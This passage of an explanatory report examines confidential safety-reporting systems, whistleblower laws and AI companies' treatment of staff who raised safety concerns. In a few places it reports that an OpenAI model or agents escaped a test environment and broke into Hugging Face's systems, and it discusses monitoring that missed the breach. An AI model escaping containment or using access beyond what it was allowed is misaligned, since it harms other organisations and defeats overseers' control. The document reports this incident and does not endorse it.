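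A rule against retaliation does little to reassure diplomats who have heard of reprisals against dissenters. The best-known case dates from the first year of the State Department's Dissent Channel. Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, sent a telegram condemning American silence about killings by the Pakistani army, and was soon recalled from his post. Some Nuclear Regulatory Commission employees have also said that dissent damaged their careers.

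### The collision over the Potomac

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes several reporting systems that might have revealed the danger beforehand.

Some people had reported the danger before the accident. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board, Price (2026) counted an average of more than 18 reports a year of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. The reports described crowded airspace, poor radio communication, controllers doing two jobs at once, and helicopters flying above their recommended altitude, all of which matched the circumstances of the accident.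 A group that met to discuss helicopter traffic had proposed changes to the route, but the FAA did not adopt them.

Automatic records also showed 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial airplane were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA's routine monitoring did not single out the airport, because it combined all traffic instead of examining helicopters separately. The agency had no standard definition of a close encounter. Helicopter operators were not routinely told when one of their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision alarm, and they were not part of the program through which airlines and controllers shared confidential reports.

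Pilots could report near misses anonymously through the Army's own system, but the brigade's safety manager had received only five reports from the helicopter's battalion in the previous year. Three were about wildlife strikes, one about covers left open on the ground and one about an off-duty event. The system offered no immunity, which may have discouraged pilots, but they were also used to telling an officer in person after landing. An inspection two months before the crash had rated the battalion's safety management 94% compliant.

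Fear played some part at the FAA. A former safety specialist at the control tower told the NTSB that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising concerns. This is one person's account, and she left the tower three years before the crash. The tower's operations manager called its safety culture "robust". But Price's presentation also lists fear of retaliation among the board's findings about the FAA's air traffic organization.

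More candor would probably have helped the Army, which knew very little. The FAA already had reports and radar data, but it lacked anyone who had to put them together and answer for the result. The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were, since 18 reports a year are easy to lose among more than 100,000. Nobody has to act on the investigators' advice either, because the NTSB can only recommend changes. In July 2026 its chair was still pressing for action on the 50 recommendations the board had made six months earlier (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

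### What an AI company could copy

The table compares the systems on five features.

| System | Independent receiver | Immunity | Removal of names | Feedback to the reporter | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | NASA | From FAA fines and suspensions, for honest mistakes | Yes | A receipt and a public newsletter | None to each report |
| Danish air traffic control | No, but separate from line managers | By law, with exceptions | Only investigators know | On receipt and after the analysis | Investigators must examine every loss of separation |
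| US railroads | NASA | From discipline for many mistakes | Yes | Newsletters, often patchy | A team reviews reports, but managers may reject its advice |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No | A rule against retaliation | Usually no | A written decision | Yes |
| State Department | No | A rule against retaliation | No | A written reply | Yes |

American systems that conceal a reporter's identity are not required to answer her, and the duty to answer usually falls on agencies that know who she is. This is partly unavoidable, because a serious reply to a technical argument often requires a conversation with the person who made it. A trusted go-between can handle some of that conversation, as NASA's analysts do when they call reporters back, although only 50% to 60% of railroad employees respond to those calls.

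Removing names from reports would help least at an AI company. Thousands of pilots might have misread the same chart, but perhaps only three people know that a model's safeguards fail in long conversations. Even without the researcher's name, the chief executive would have a one-in-three chance of guessing who reported the problem, and a better chance if the other two never complain. Multer and colleagues found that confidentiality was already a weakness at small railroads. NASA holds most railroad reports for at least 30 days so that managers can't easily connect a report with an event, but that would be too late for a model launching in two weeks. NASA's faster procedure for urgent hazards takes up to five days, which would be soon enough but would protect the reporter less.

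Immunity would carry over only in part. A pilot who reports her own mistake may avoid a suspension. The researcher has found a fault in other people's work, so there is no penalty to escape, and protection from retaliation is what's needed. Immunity would be more useful to an engineer who had skipped a required test and wanted to admit it before the launch.

An independent receiver would work well at an AI company if it had the skill and access to check the reporter's claim. It could rerun her test and present the result as its own, so that people would argue about the model and not about her. If it tested every model for failures in long conversations before launch, nobody could infer from its finding that anyone had complained. Feedback would also be easy to copy. Naviair contacts reporters twice, when a report arrives and when the analysis ends, which would suit a company whose staff doubt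 that anyone reads what they send.

The duty to respond matters most when the fault is the leader's own decision. If the chief executive has chosen to launch without fixing the safeguards, a confidential report that goes to the chief executive adds little, because he or she already knows. The reply would have to come before the launch, from people who can overrule the chief executive, such as the board of directors. Giving them five days to answer in writing would limit the delay from a mistaken report and leave a record of who had known about the fault.

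## Whistleblower laws and their measured effects

A confidential reporting system hides an employee's name, while a whistleblower law gives her a claim against an employer who learns it and punishes her. Such a law usually covers only protected disclosures, which are reports of a kind the statute lists, made to someone it allows. In the earlier model of an outside arbiter, the law's deterrent effect on a leader is π*D*, the probability that a court penalizes retaliation times the leader's loss from the penalty. Economists have measured the effects of these laws mainly in cases of fraud and unsafe workplaces, where governments keep records. The laws written for AI staff are too new to have a track record.

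### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used shareholder lawsuits to identify 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, then traced who first brought each one to light. Employees revealed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 7%.

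Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The economists attribute the difference to financial rewards. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has cheated the federal government and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The government pays for much of American health care, so fraud there often qualifies. Fraud may also be easier for employees to notice in health care, since a billing clerk can spot a false invoice more easily than a bank teller can spot a false balance sheet.

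Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Beri and Baker found a lower share among well-known whistleblowers, but both samples leave out people who reported a problem quietly and had it fixed.

Advocates often credit employees with exposing a larger share of fraud. Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. Those percentages match a survey of professional fraud examiners that also counts tips from customers and suppliers and covers mostly much smaller frauds. Neither figure shows how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet, because both leave out frauds that nobody exposed.

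### Cheaper retaliation, cash rewards and hotlines

*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tests whether fear of lost income keeps employees silent. American states raise unemployment benefits at different times. An increase reduces the income a worker loses if she is dismissed after complaining, but doesn't change the workplace. When benefits rose, employees made more complaints about unsafe workplaces to the federal regulator.

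This is good evidence that the threat of dismissal silences some people, since higher benefits don't make factories more dangerous. But higher benefits also make weak complaints less risky to file, so the number of complaints alone can't show how much regulators learned. Raising benefits would also do little for AI staff. Unemployment benefits typically replace a few hundred dollars a week, while Ganz and Koch put median self-reported pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, or nearly $11,000 a week.

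Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos tested the effect of larger rewards in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), using the False Claims Act. Federal appeals courts in different regions have interpreted the act more or less generously, which changed the reward a whistleblower could expect in some states but not in others. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also investigated the suits for longer and joined or settled a larger share of them, which suggests that the money did not mainly attract worthless claims.

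If the chief executive in the launch example releases a faulty model without breaking any law, there is no fine from which to pay a whistleblower a reward. If an AI company breaks California's AI safety law, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A reward of a fifth of that would be $200,000, less than half a year's pay for the median engineer.

Most employees who report a problem tell their employer first, and Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied that stage in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They used a hotline provider's records of about two million reports from more than a thousand listed American firms. Firms whose employees used the hotline more had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines in later years. In a 2018 summary for Harvard Business Review, they reported that an increase of one standard deviation in use was associated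 with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. That increase is roughly the gap between an average firm and one that ranks above five-sixths of the others.

The result fits Edmondson's finding that hospital units with more recorded errors seemed to be more open. It does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, since a firm with decent managers may get more reports because staff trust it and fewer lawsuits because it behaves better. Still, a busy hotline is probably a good sign, even if an executive takes it as a sign of trouble.

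### How often retaliation claims succeed

Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed in 2002 after the fraud at the energy company Enron, bars listed companies from punishing employees who report fraud against shareholders. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined the first three years of decisions under the law. Labor Department investigators ruled for the employee in 3.6% of cases, and administrative judges did so in 6.5% of appeals.

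Many employees lost their cases before anyone considered whether the company had retaliated. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2010 the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. It dismissed many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary and not for the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries that year, and the Supreme Court later extended it to contractors' employees. In 2024 the court ruled that employees don't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Success rates may therefore be higher now than in Moberly's figures.

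Win rates also leave out settlements. Suppose 100 employees file claims, 20 settle for money, 15 give up, and investigators decide the remaining 65 and uphold 3. The win rate is under 5%, but 23 employees either settled for money or won. Companies are most likely to settle the strongest claims, so the claims that reach a decision tend to be weaker. A low win rate also can't show how many of the losing employees had suffered retaliation.

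A rough calculation gives some idea of the deterrent. Suppose a company dismisses the median Anthropic engineer, she is out of work for a year, and a law awards her double back pay. If a court counts her shares as pay, the company owes about $1.1 million. If the company has a 5% chance of losing, its expected cost is about $56,000. If the court counts only her salary, roughly half the total, the expected cost is about $28,000. Legal fees and bad publicity add to this, but a month's delay to a major launch could cost an AI company far more.

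### The law for AI staff in late 2026

The United States has no single law that protects all private-sector whistleblowers, so a researcher's legal protection depends on where she works and what she reports. The table compares four laws in force with the main federal proposal.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Proof and remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees of any employer | A suspected violation of any law or regulation | Government, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The report need only have contributed to the punishment. Damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
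| California SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess or manage critical safety risks | A danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a risk colleague with authority to investigate | The same test. Court orders and legal fees |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A superior or a public body | The employer can defend itself by showing another reason. Reinstatement, back pay and sometimes punitive damages |
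| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | A breach of EU law in listed fields | An internal channel, an authority or, in limited cases, the public | The employer must prove it had another reason. Each country sets the remedies |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors, current and former | A violation of federal law, a poor response to a serious danger, or weak security against theft | Regulators, the attorney general, police, Congress or a superior | The report need only have contributed. Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

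The rules of proof matter because employers usually have another reason they can give for punishing an employee. Under the California laws and the federal bill, an employee must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. Courts don't put a number on that phrase, but if it meant 75% certainty, an employer that showed a 60% chance it would have written the bad review anyway would lose. The same evidence would be enough under the ordinary standard, which requires a probability above 50%.

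#### California

California law matters most because most leading AI companies are headquartered there. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes Section 1102.5, which protects an employee even when reporting the problem is part of her job. That helps a safety researcher, whose employer might elsewhere argue that she was only doing her work and so was not a whistleblower. Since 2024, California has also presumed retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut this. A poor review six months later would fall outside that period.

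SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest must let risk staff report anonymously inside the company and must send the reporter monthly updates. These developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Violating the framework is illegal, so any of the company's California employees can report a violation under section 1102.5, whatever their job.

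The protection for reporting dangers is much narrower. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and the harm must come from a listed cause, such as help with biological weapons or an autonomous cyberattack. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. An earlier draft had also covered contractors.

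#### New York and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law protects reports of a danger even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call it the exception among states, but Illinois has a similar rule. An employee in New York must usually try to tell her employer before going to a public body. The state's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law much like SB 53, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will create more legal duties, and staff there will be able to report breaches of them.

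The EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblowing Directive's protections to people who report violations of the Act. Kodama and Chen wrote in January that employees with contracts under EU law would gain these protections in August 2026. The directive requires whoever receives a report to acknowledge it within seven days and give a substantive answer within three months. These deadlines address the fear that nobody will act, but three months is too long to wait if the report concerns a model launching in two weeks.

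Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have made a wider promise. They agreed not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities reasonably grounded information, learned through their work for the company, about "systemic risks" from its models. Those risks include cyber offense, with no minimum number of deaths. But the companies made this commitment to a regulator, and a Californian who suffered retaliation could not necessarily sue over it.

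#### The federal bill

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The bill would let an employee complain to the Labor Department and, if the department did not rule within 180 days, sue her employer before a federal jury. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, but an employee could lose her claim much sooner. She must first complain to the Labor Department under the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which gives her only 90 days. Unless Congress clarifies this, an engineer who spends four months looking for a lawyer might be too late.

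Gitau and colleagues support the bill but list people and losses it would miss. A researcher at an outside testing organization may have no contract with the AI company and therefore no claim against it. The bill also does nothing for a foreign employee who would lose the right to stay in the country along with her job. It does not mention shares, which make up about half of many engineers' pay. Courts may well count lost shares as lost pay, but a researcher can't be sure of that when deciding whether to speak.

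The bill has made little progress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups urged the chair of the Senate committee that holds the bill to support it, but Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed in June 2026 that the committee had taken no action in over a year. On June 24, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons filed a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning it was available for a vote but had not received one.

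The defense bill then stalled in the Senate in July, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by October 15, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. The AI protections were therefore still a proposal.

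Another proposal might remove some protection. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) contains its own whistleblower provisions, but it would also override state laws on AI model development, including California's and New York's, for three years. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would spare state laws of general application, so Section 1102.5 would presumably survive. SB 53's rules might not, and employees can't report a violation of a rule that no longer applies. The draft would also require safety frameworks, so breaching one might violate federal law instead.

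Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders or a breach of SEC rules, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out. The law would help a researcher whose company had told investors that its safeguards worked when it knew they didn't.

### The launch example under two laws

Suppose the researcher thinks that criminals using the new model could break into hospitals, injure perhaps a dozen patients and do $200 million in damage. That harm would be serious but well below SB 53's thresholds, and suppose that launching the model would break no law. The table shows how she and three other people would fare if they reported the fault to a superior and the company punished them. The middle column differs only in assuming that the company's published framework had promised to fix such faults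 before any launch.

| Person | California law, no promise broken | California law, published promise broken | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher on the staff | No protection | Protected | Probably protected once the company fails to respond properly |
| Engineer on the staff with no safety role | No protection | Protected | The same |
| Contractor who tests the model | No protection | Probably none | The same |
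| Employee of an outside testing group that the company doesn't pay | No protection | Probably none | Probably none |

In California, then, her protection depends on what her employer chose to publish. She would have a strong claim if the company had promised to fix a particular kind of fault, but little protection if it had promised only to "consider appropriate mitigations". Companies that want to limit their legal risk have a reason to write vague frameworks, which also limit what their staff can safely report. She might still have a claim under the common law, the rules that judges have developed, if a court decided that firing her violated public policy, but she couldn't rely on that in advance.

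The federal act would protect reports of "any failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, but not reports of the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues object that an employee would have to show both that the danger was real and that the company handled it badly, and that the company could call any response, however weak, appropriate. When the researcher first reports the fault, nobody else knows about it, so the company has had no chance to respond. Its lawyers could argue that this first report, the one her chief executive most needs, was not protected. Her position would improve if the executive decided to launch anyway and she objected again or told a senator.

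New York's law would protect her first report to her manager, because it requires only that she reasonably believe there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The risk to hospital patients matters because a danger to companies' money alone might not qualify.

If she goes outside the company, she also risks liability for revealing trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who describes how to defeat the model's safeguards, without alleging a crime, may not be covered. The proposed act protects only "lawful" disclosures and does not specify whether hers would qualify.

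### How wide the protection should be

Supporters of a broad law want it to cover warnings about any substantial and specific danger, whether or not the company broke a rule or responded properly. They argue mainly that legislators write rules after they understand a risk, and AI staff often see a risk first. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might have had no protection, because it is unclear which law the warning would have concerned. When the federal bill appeared, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said that employees have "firsthand knowledge of practices that may jeopardize public safety" (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

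The phrase has protected federal employees for decades, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. But most federal employees don't work on products whose details would be worth millions to a competitor.

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* favors new protections but warns against making them too broad. If a law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could hire a rival's engineer to learn the rival's methods and pass this off as whistleblowing. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments copy it. In the launch example, a public post explaining how the safeguards fail could cause some of the break-ins the researcher wants to prevent.

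Much of this risk depends on who receives the report. The federal bill protects a broad range of warnings to a superior or a regulator, but not the same warnings to the press. LawAI suggests a designated government office that can handle secrets securely. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, while Ganz and Koch advise against such protection because it has no precedent in the United States. Karl Koch co-wrote both papers, which appeared in the same month.

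A broad law may also attract false claims, as protection did in the Hamburg experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues. A vague standard makes this more likely, since almost any AI model poses some danger to someone. Illinois requires only a "good faith belief" in the danger, which covers an employee who is sincere but badly mistaken. The federal bill and New York require a reasonable belief, which Ganz and Koch define as one that a person with similar expertise would share in the same circumstances. A researcher with test results would meet either requirement, but someone with only a bad feeling about the model might meet only the Illinois one.

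Managers also worry that a poor worker will report something and become impossible to dismiss. The clear-and-convincing standard does make dismissal harder, especially for a manager who had good reasons but never wrote them down. A 90-day presumption of retaliation strengthens the incentive to file a report just before a bad review. But employees have won few of the decided cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same standard. The main burden on employers may be the time and money they spend defending themselves, even against false claims.

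Evidence from outside the laboratory supports a broad law more than the Hamburg game does. Rewards under the False Claims Act brought in more suits without an obvious fall in quality. But those suits need details of particular payments, which are easier to check than a prediction that a model will be dangerous. A reasonable compromise would broadly protect employees who report such predictions inside the company, where experts can test them quickly, and require stronger grounds for reporting them to the government. SB 53 instead applies the same high threshold to reporting to a manager as to reporting to the attorney general.

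### When the government is the feared party

All these laws assume that the government wants to hear the report and will punish the employer who tried to suppress it. That assumption fails if the employee's news would embarrass the government, for example by showing that an agency was using an AI system to watch the president's critics.

The offices that receive and enforce complaints belong to the government the whistleblower fears, and officials who may lose their jobs for upholding a complaint are in much the same position as she is. Under the proposed federal act, she would first complain to the secretary of labor, whom the president can dismiss. Federal employees who suffer retaliation can go to the Office of Special Counsel, but President Trump removed its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025. Lau and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned 90 years of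 precedent by ruling that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

Governments can also withdraw guidance that employees have relied on. In 2024 the consumer finance regulator warned companies in a circular that broad confidentiality agreements could violate whistleblower law. It later withdrew the circular, and on May 13, 2026, Senator Peter Welch asked the Senate to take up a resolution against the withdrawal (Congressional Record, 2026).

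An official can avoid a law aimed at employers by pressing a company to punish the whistleblower. On May 21, the Senate passed a bill to protect government contractors' employees when a federal employee orders the reprisal (Congressional Record, 2026). Even under such a law, the whistleblower would have to prove that someone gave the order, and an official can make his wishes known without giving an order.

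AI companies have particular reason to keep the government happy. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the treasury secretary about a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models from the public worldwide. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. The researcher in our example found the same kind of fault, so a chief executive who remembers this may be more anxious to keep the finding from the government. A ban on retaliation doesn't change what the company could lose if the government finds out.

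A law helps most here when it lets the employee turn to someone the administration doesn't control. The federal bill would protect reports to any member of Congress, including members of the opposition, and would eventually let her take her case to a jury. State attorneys general answer to their own voters. But none of them can easily act on a secret government program, because they may not be allowed to see the evidence, and an employee who shows it to them without authorization may be prosecuted and imprisoned, a risk that a right to double back pay does little to offset.

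## AI companies' promises to staff and what followed

Where the law protects an AI researcher poorly, she has to rely on her employer's promises and its treatment of earlier critics. Much of the public record concerns OpenAI, partly because it has published more of its rules than most rivals and partly because many of its former staff have spoken out. A company that kept everyone quiet would leave no record, so OpenAI's prominence doesn't show that it is the harshest employer.

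### Shares in exchange for silence

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused risked losing vested shares, and signers could not reveal that the agreement existed. The practice appears to have been common since 2017, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

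Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety, refused to sign the exit agreement when he resigned in April 2024. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued them at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote about his decision and the expected loss on an internet forum in May, and within a week the news site Vox had reported the agreement's terms. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested shares. OpenAI then told former employees that it had never cancelled any. It promised to drop the clause from its standard exit agreements and to release people who had signed, except where the company had also promised not to criticize them.

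Altman apologized and said he had not known that the agreements let the company take back shares. Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about the provision and approved it.

OpenAI may well never have taken anyone's shares, but the threat to take them could work without being carried out. By one estimate more than 500 people may have signed. Five have said publicly that the company released them, though others may have seen no reason to announce it.

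Kokotajlo had also agreed to confidentiality when he joined OpenAI, and that agreement still bound him after he left. The company could therefore protect its secrets without asking anyone to give up the right to criticize it.

Other companies used similar terms. In July 2024, after a public discussion of Anthropic's severance agreements, one of its co-founders wrote that the company had been removing such clauses since June 1 and would not enforce the old ones. A British member of parliament said that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook (now Meta), faced a fine of $50,000 each time she broke an order not to disparage the company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, lists the case in its record of disputes, along with Meta's defense that she signed the agreement voluntarily.

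### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for four promises. The first three were to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to support open debate, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. The fourth and most ambitious, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), was not to punish people who publicly shared confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints the letter's text.

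OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was important. It pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened about two months earlier and to its board's new safety committee. It did not accept the fourth promise. Google did not comment.

Five of the signatories still worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The four at OpenAI signed anonymously. The fifth, Neel Nanda, used his name and still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, so signing doesn't seem to have ended his career. But he had signed a general statement about the industry, which is less awkward for an employer than an objection to a specific upcoming launch.

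In July, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. Five senators wrote to Altman about the same agreements. The SEC has not said publicly whether it acted.

### Departures with more than one explanation

The dispute over the exit agreements was fairly easy to settle because reporters could read the contracts, but dismissals are harder to judge. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

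Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had warned the board that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and that human resources had reprimanded him for it. OpenAI said that his warnings did not lead to his departure. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers after removing sensitive details, and that such discussions were normal at the company. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the case against Aschenbrenner was empty if this account was right, and that a company that really did forbid such conversations would be worse.

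Another possible explanation has little to do with safety or leaks. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Aschenbrenner had also declined to sign the staff letter calling for the board to resign.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed the vice president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT and had doubted that the company could keep them from teenagers. OpenAI told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation false, and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Neither side has published the personnel file that could settle the matter.

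Other critics have resigned. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week that February, including an Anthropic safety researcher who published a two-page letter of warning. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew more attention from lawmakers. Huo reports that Coxon resigned partly because OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, an incident OpenAI revealed in July.

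Coxon was not fired by Anthropic, so nobody had to work out the reason for a dismissal. Coxon left before any stock vested. An employee with several million dollars in unvested shares would give up far more by resigning in protest, so the frankest criticism a company receives may come from its newest employees.

### Three dismissals in the fall of 2026

After the break-in, OpenAI let two outside organizations, Redwood Research and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), examine its internal records. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, published a detailed report in late August. On September 12 Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access in general. By October 1 OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

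The table gives the reasons the three say they heard. It draws on *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Huo, ABC News and Forlini, 2026).

| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | Employee's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation | The way Korbak had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was the job |
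| Mikita Balesni | The break-in, and work with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He shared no company secrets, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sending them |
| Jasmine Wang | Program manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | The company had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it |

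OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator, but it gave no details. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied telling a news site about problems with monitoring the company's newest model. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or limit METR's access, and they wrote that firing people so abruptly was "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". OpenAI answered that it agreed with their recommendations and would keep working with outside evaluators.

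The three had heard from former colleagues, but they also had an obvious interest in the claim that others were now afraid. If employees really had become afraid to speak up, OpenAI might have seen fewer hotline reports or fewer objections in launch meetings, but only the company has those figures.

Later that month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found they had set their messages to disappear. The expert was Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood when they exchanged the messages. The researchers say they never gave confidential information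 to anyone outside the company.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. Many people use them for privacy, but they stop a company from checking what its staff told an outsider. An employer with secrets to protect therefore has a reason to forbid them at work.

On October 29, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and gave him until November 13 to answer 11 sets of questions. Their letter also cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If so, fear did not stop the employees from warning executives. Also on October 29, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the incident, its new monitoring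 system raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. That suggests the two employees had a point, although a break-in is easier to detect when engineers already know how it happened.

### What colleagues conclude

A justified dismissal and a retaliatory one can look the same from outside. In both, the company says someone broke a rule and declines to elaborate, and the employee says the rule was a pretext. Outsiders can infer little from the company's silence, because even an honest employer may keep quiet to protect a former employee's privacy, avoid a lawsuit or avoid repeating a leaked secret.

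Colleagues still have to decide whether to speak up themselves. Suppose a fair company dismisses 2% of its outspoken safety staff each year for real misconduct. A vindictive company dismisses the same 2% and another 4% for speaking out. An employee thinks there is a 30% chance that she works for the vindictive kind, and then hears that an outspoken colleague has lost his job. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to 56%:

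(0.3 × 0.06) / (0.3 × 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.56.

Yet the chance that this dismissal was retaliation is only 37.5%. She can reasonably believe both that her colleague probably deserved to be dismissed and that her employer probably retaliates. So a fair company may frighten its staff by dismissing someone who broke the rules. Its executives will think the fear is irrational because they know the facts of the case.

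Three dismissals after one investigation shouldn't count as three pieces of evidence, since one decision may explain them all. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. If a sales manager had kept access to an executive's inbox and received only a warning, Wang's dismissal would look suspicious. If OpenAI had dismissed several employees who hadn't spoken out for using disappearing messages, the other two dismissals would look more ordinary. Colleagues may know of such cases, so they can judge better than outsiders, but they also hear rumors. Wang said people inside the company were spreading vague ones to discredit the three.

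### What the written policies promise

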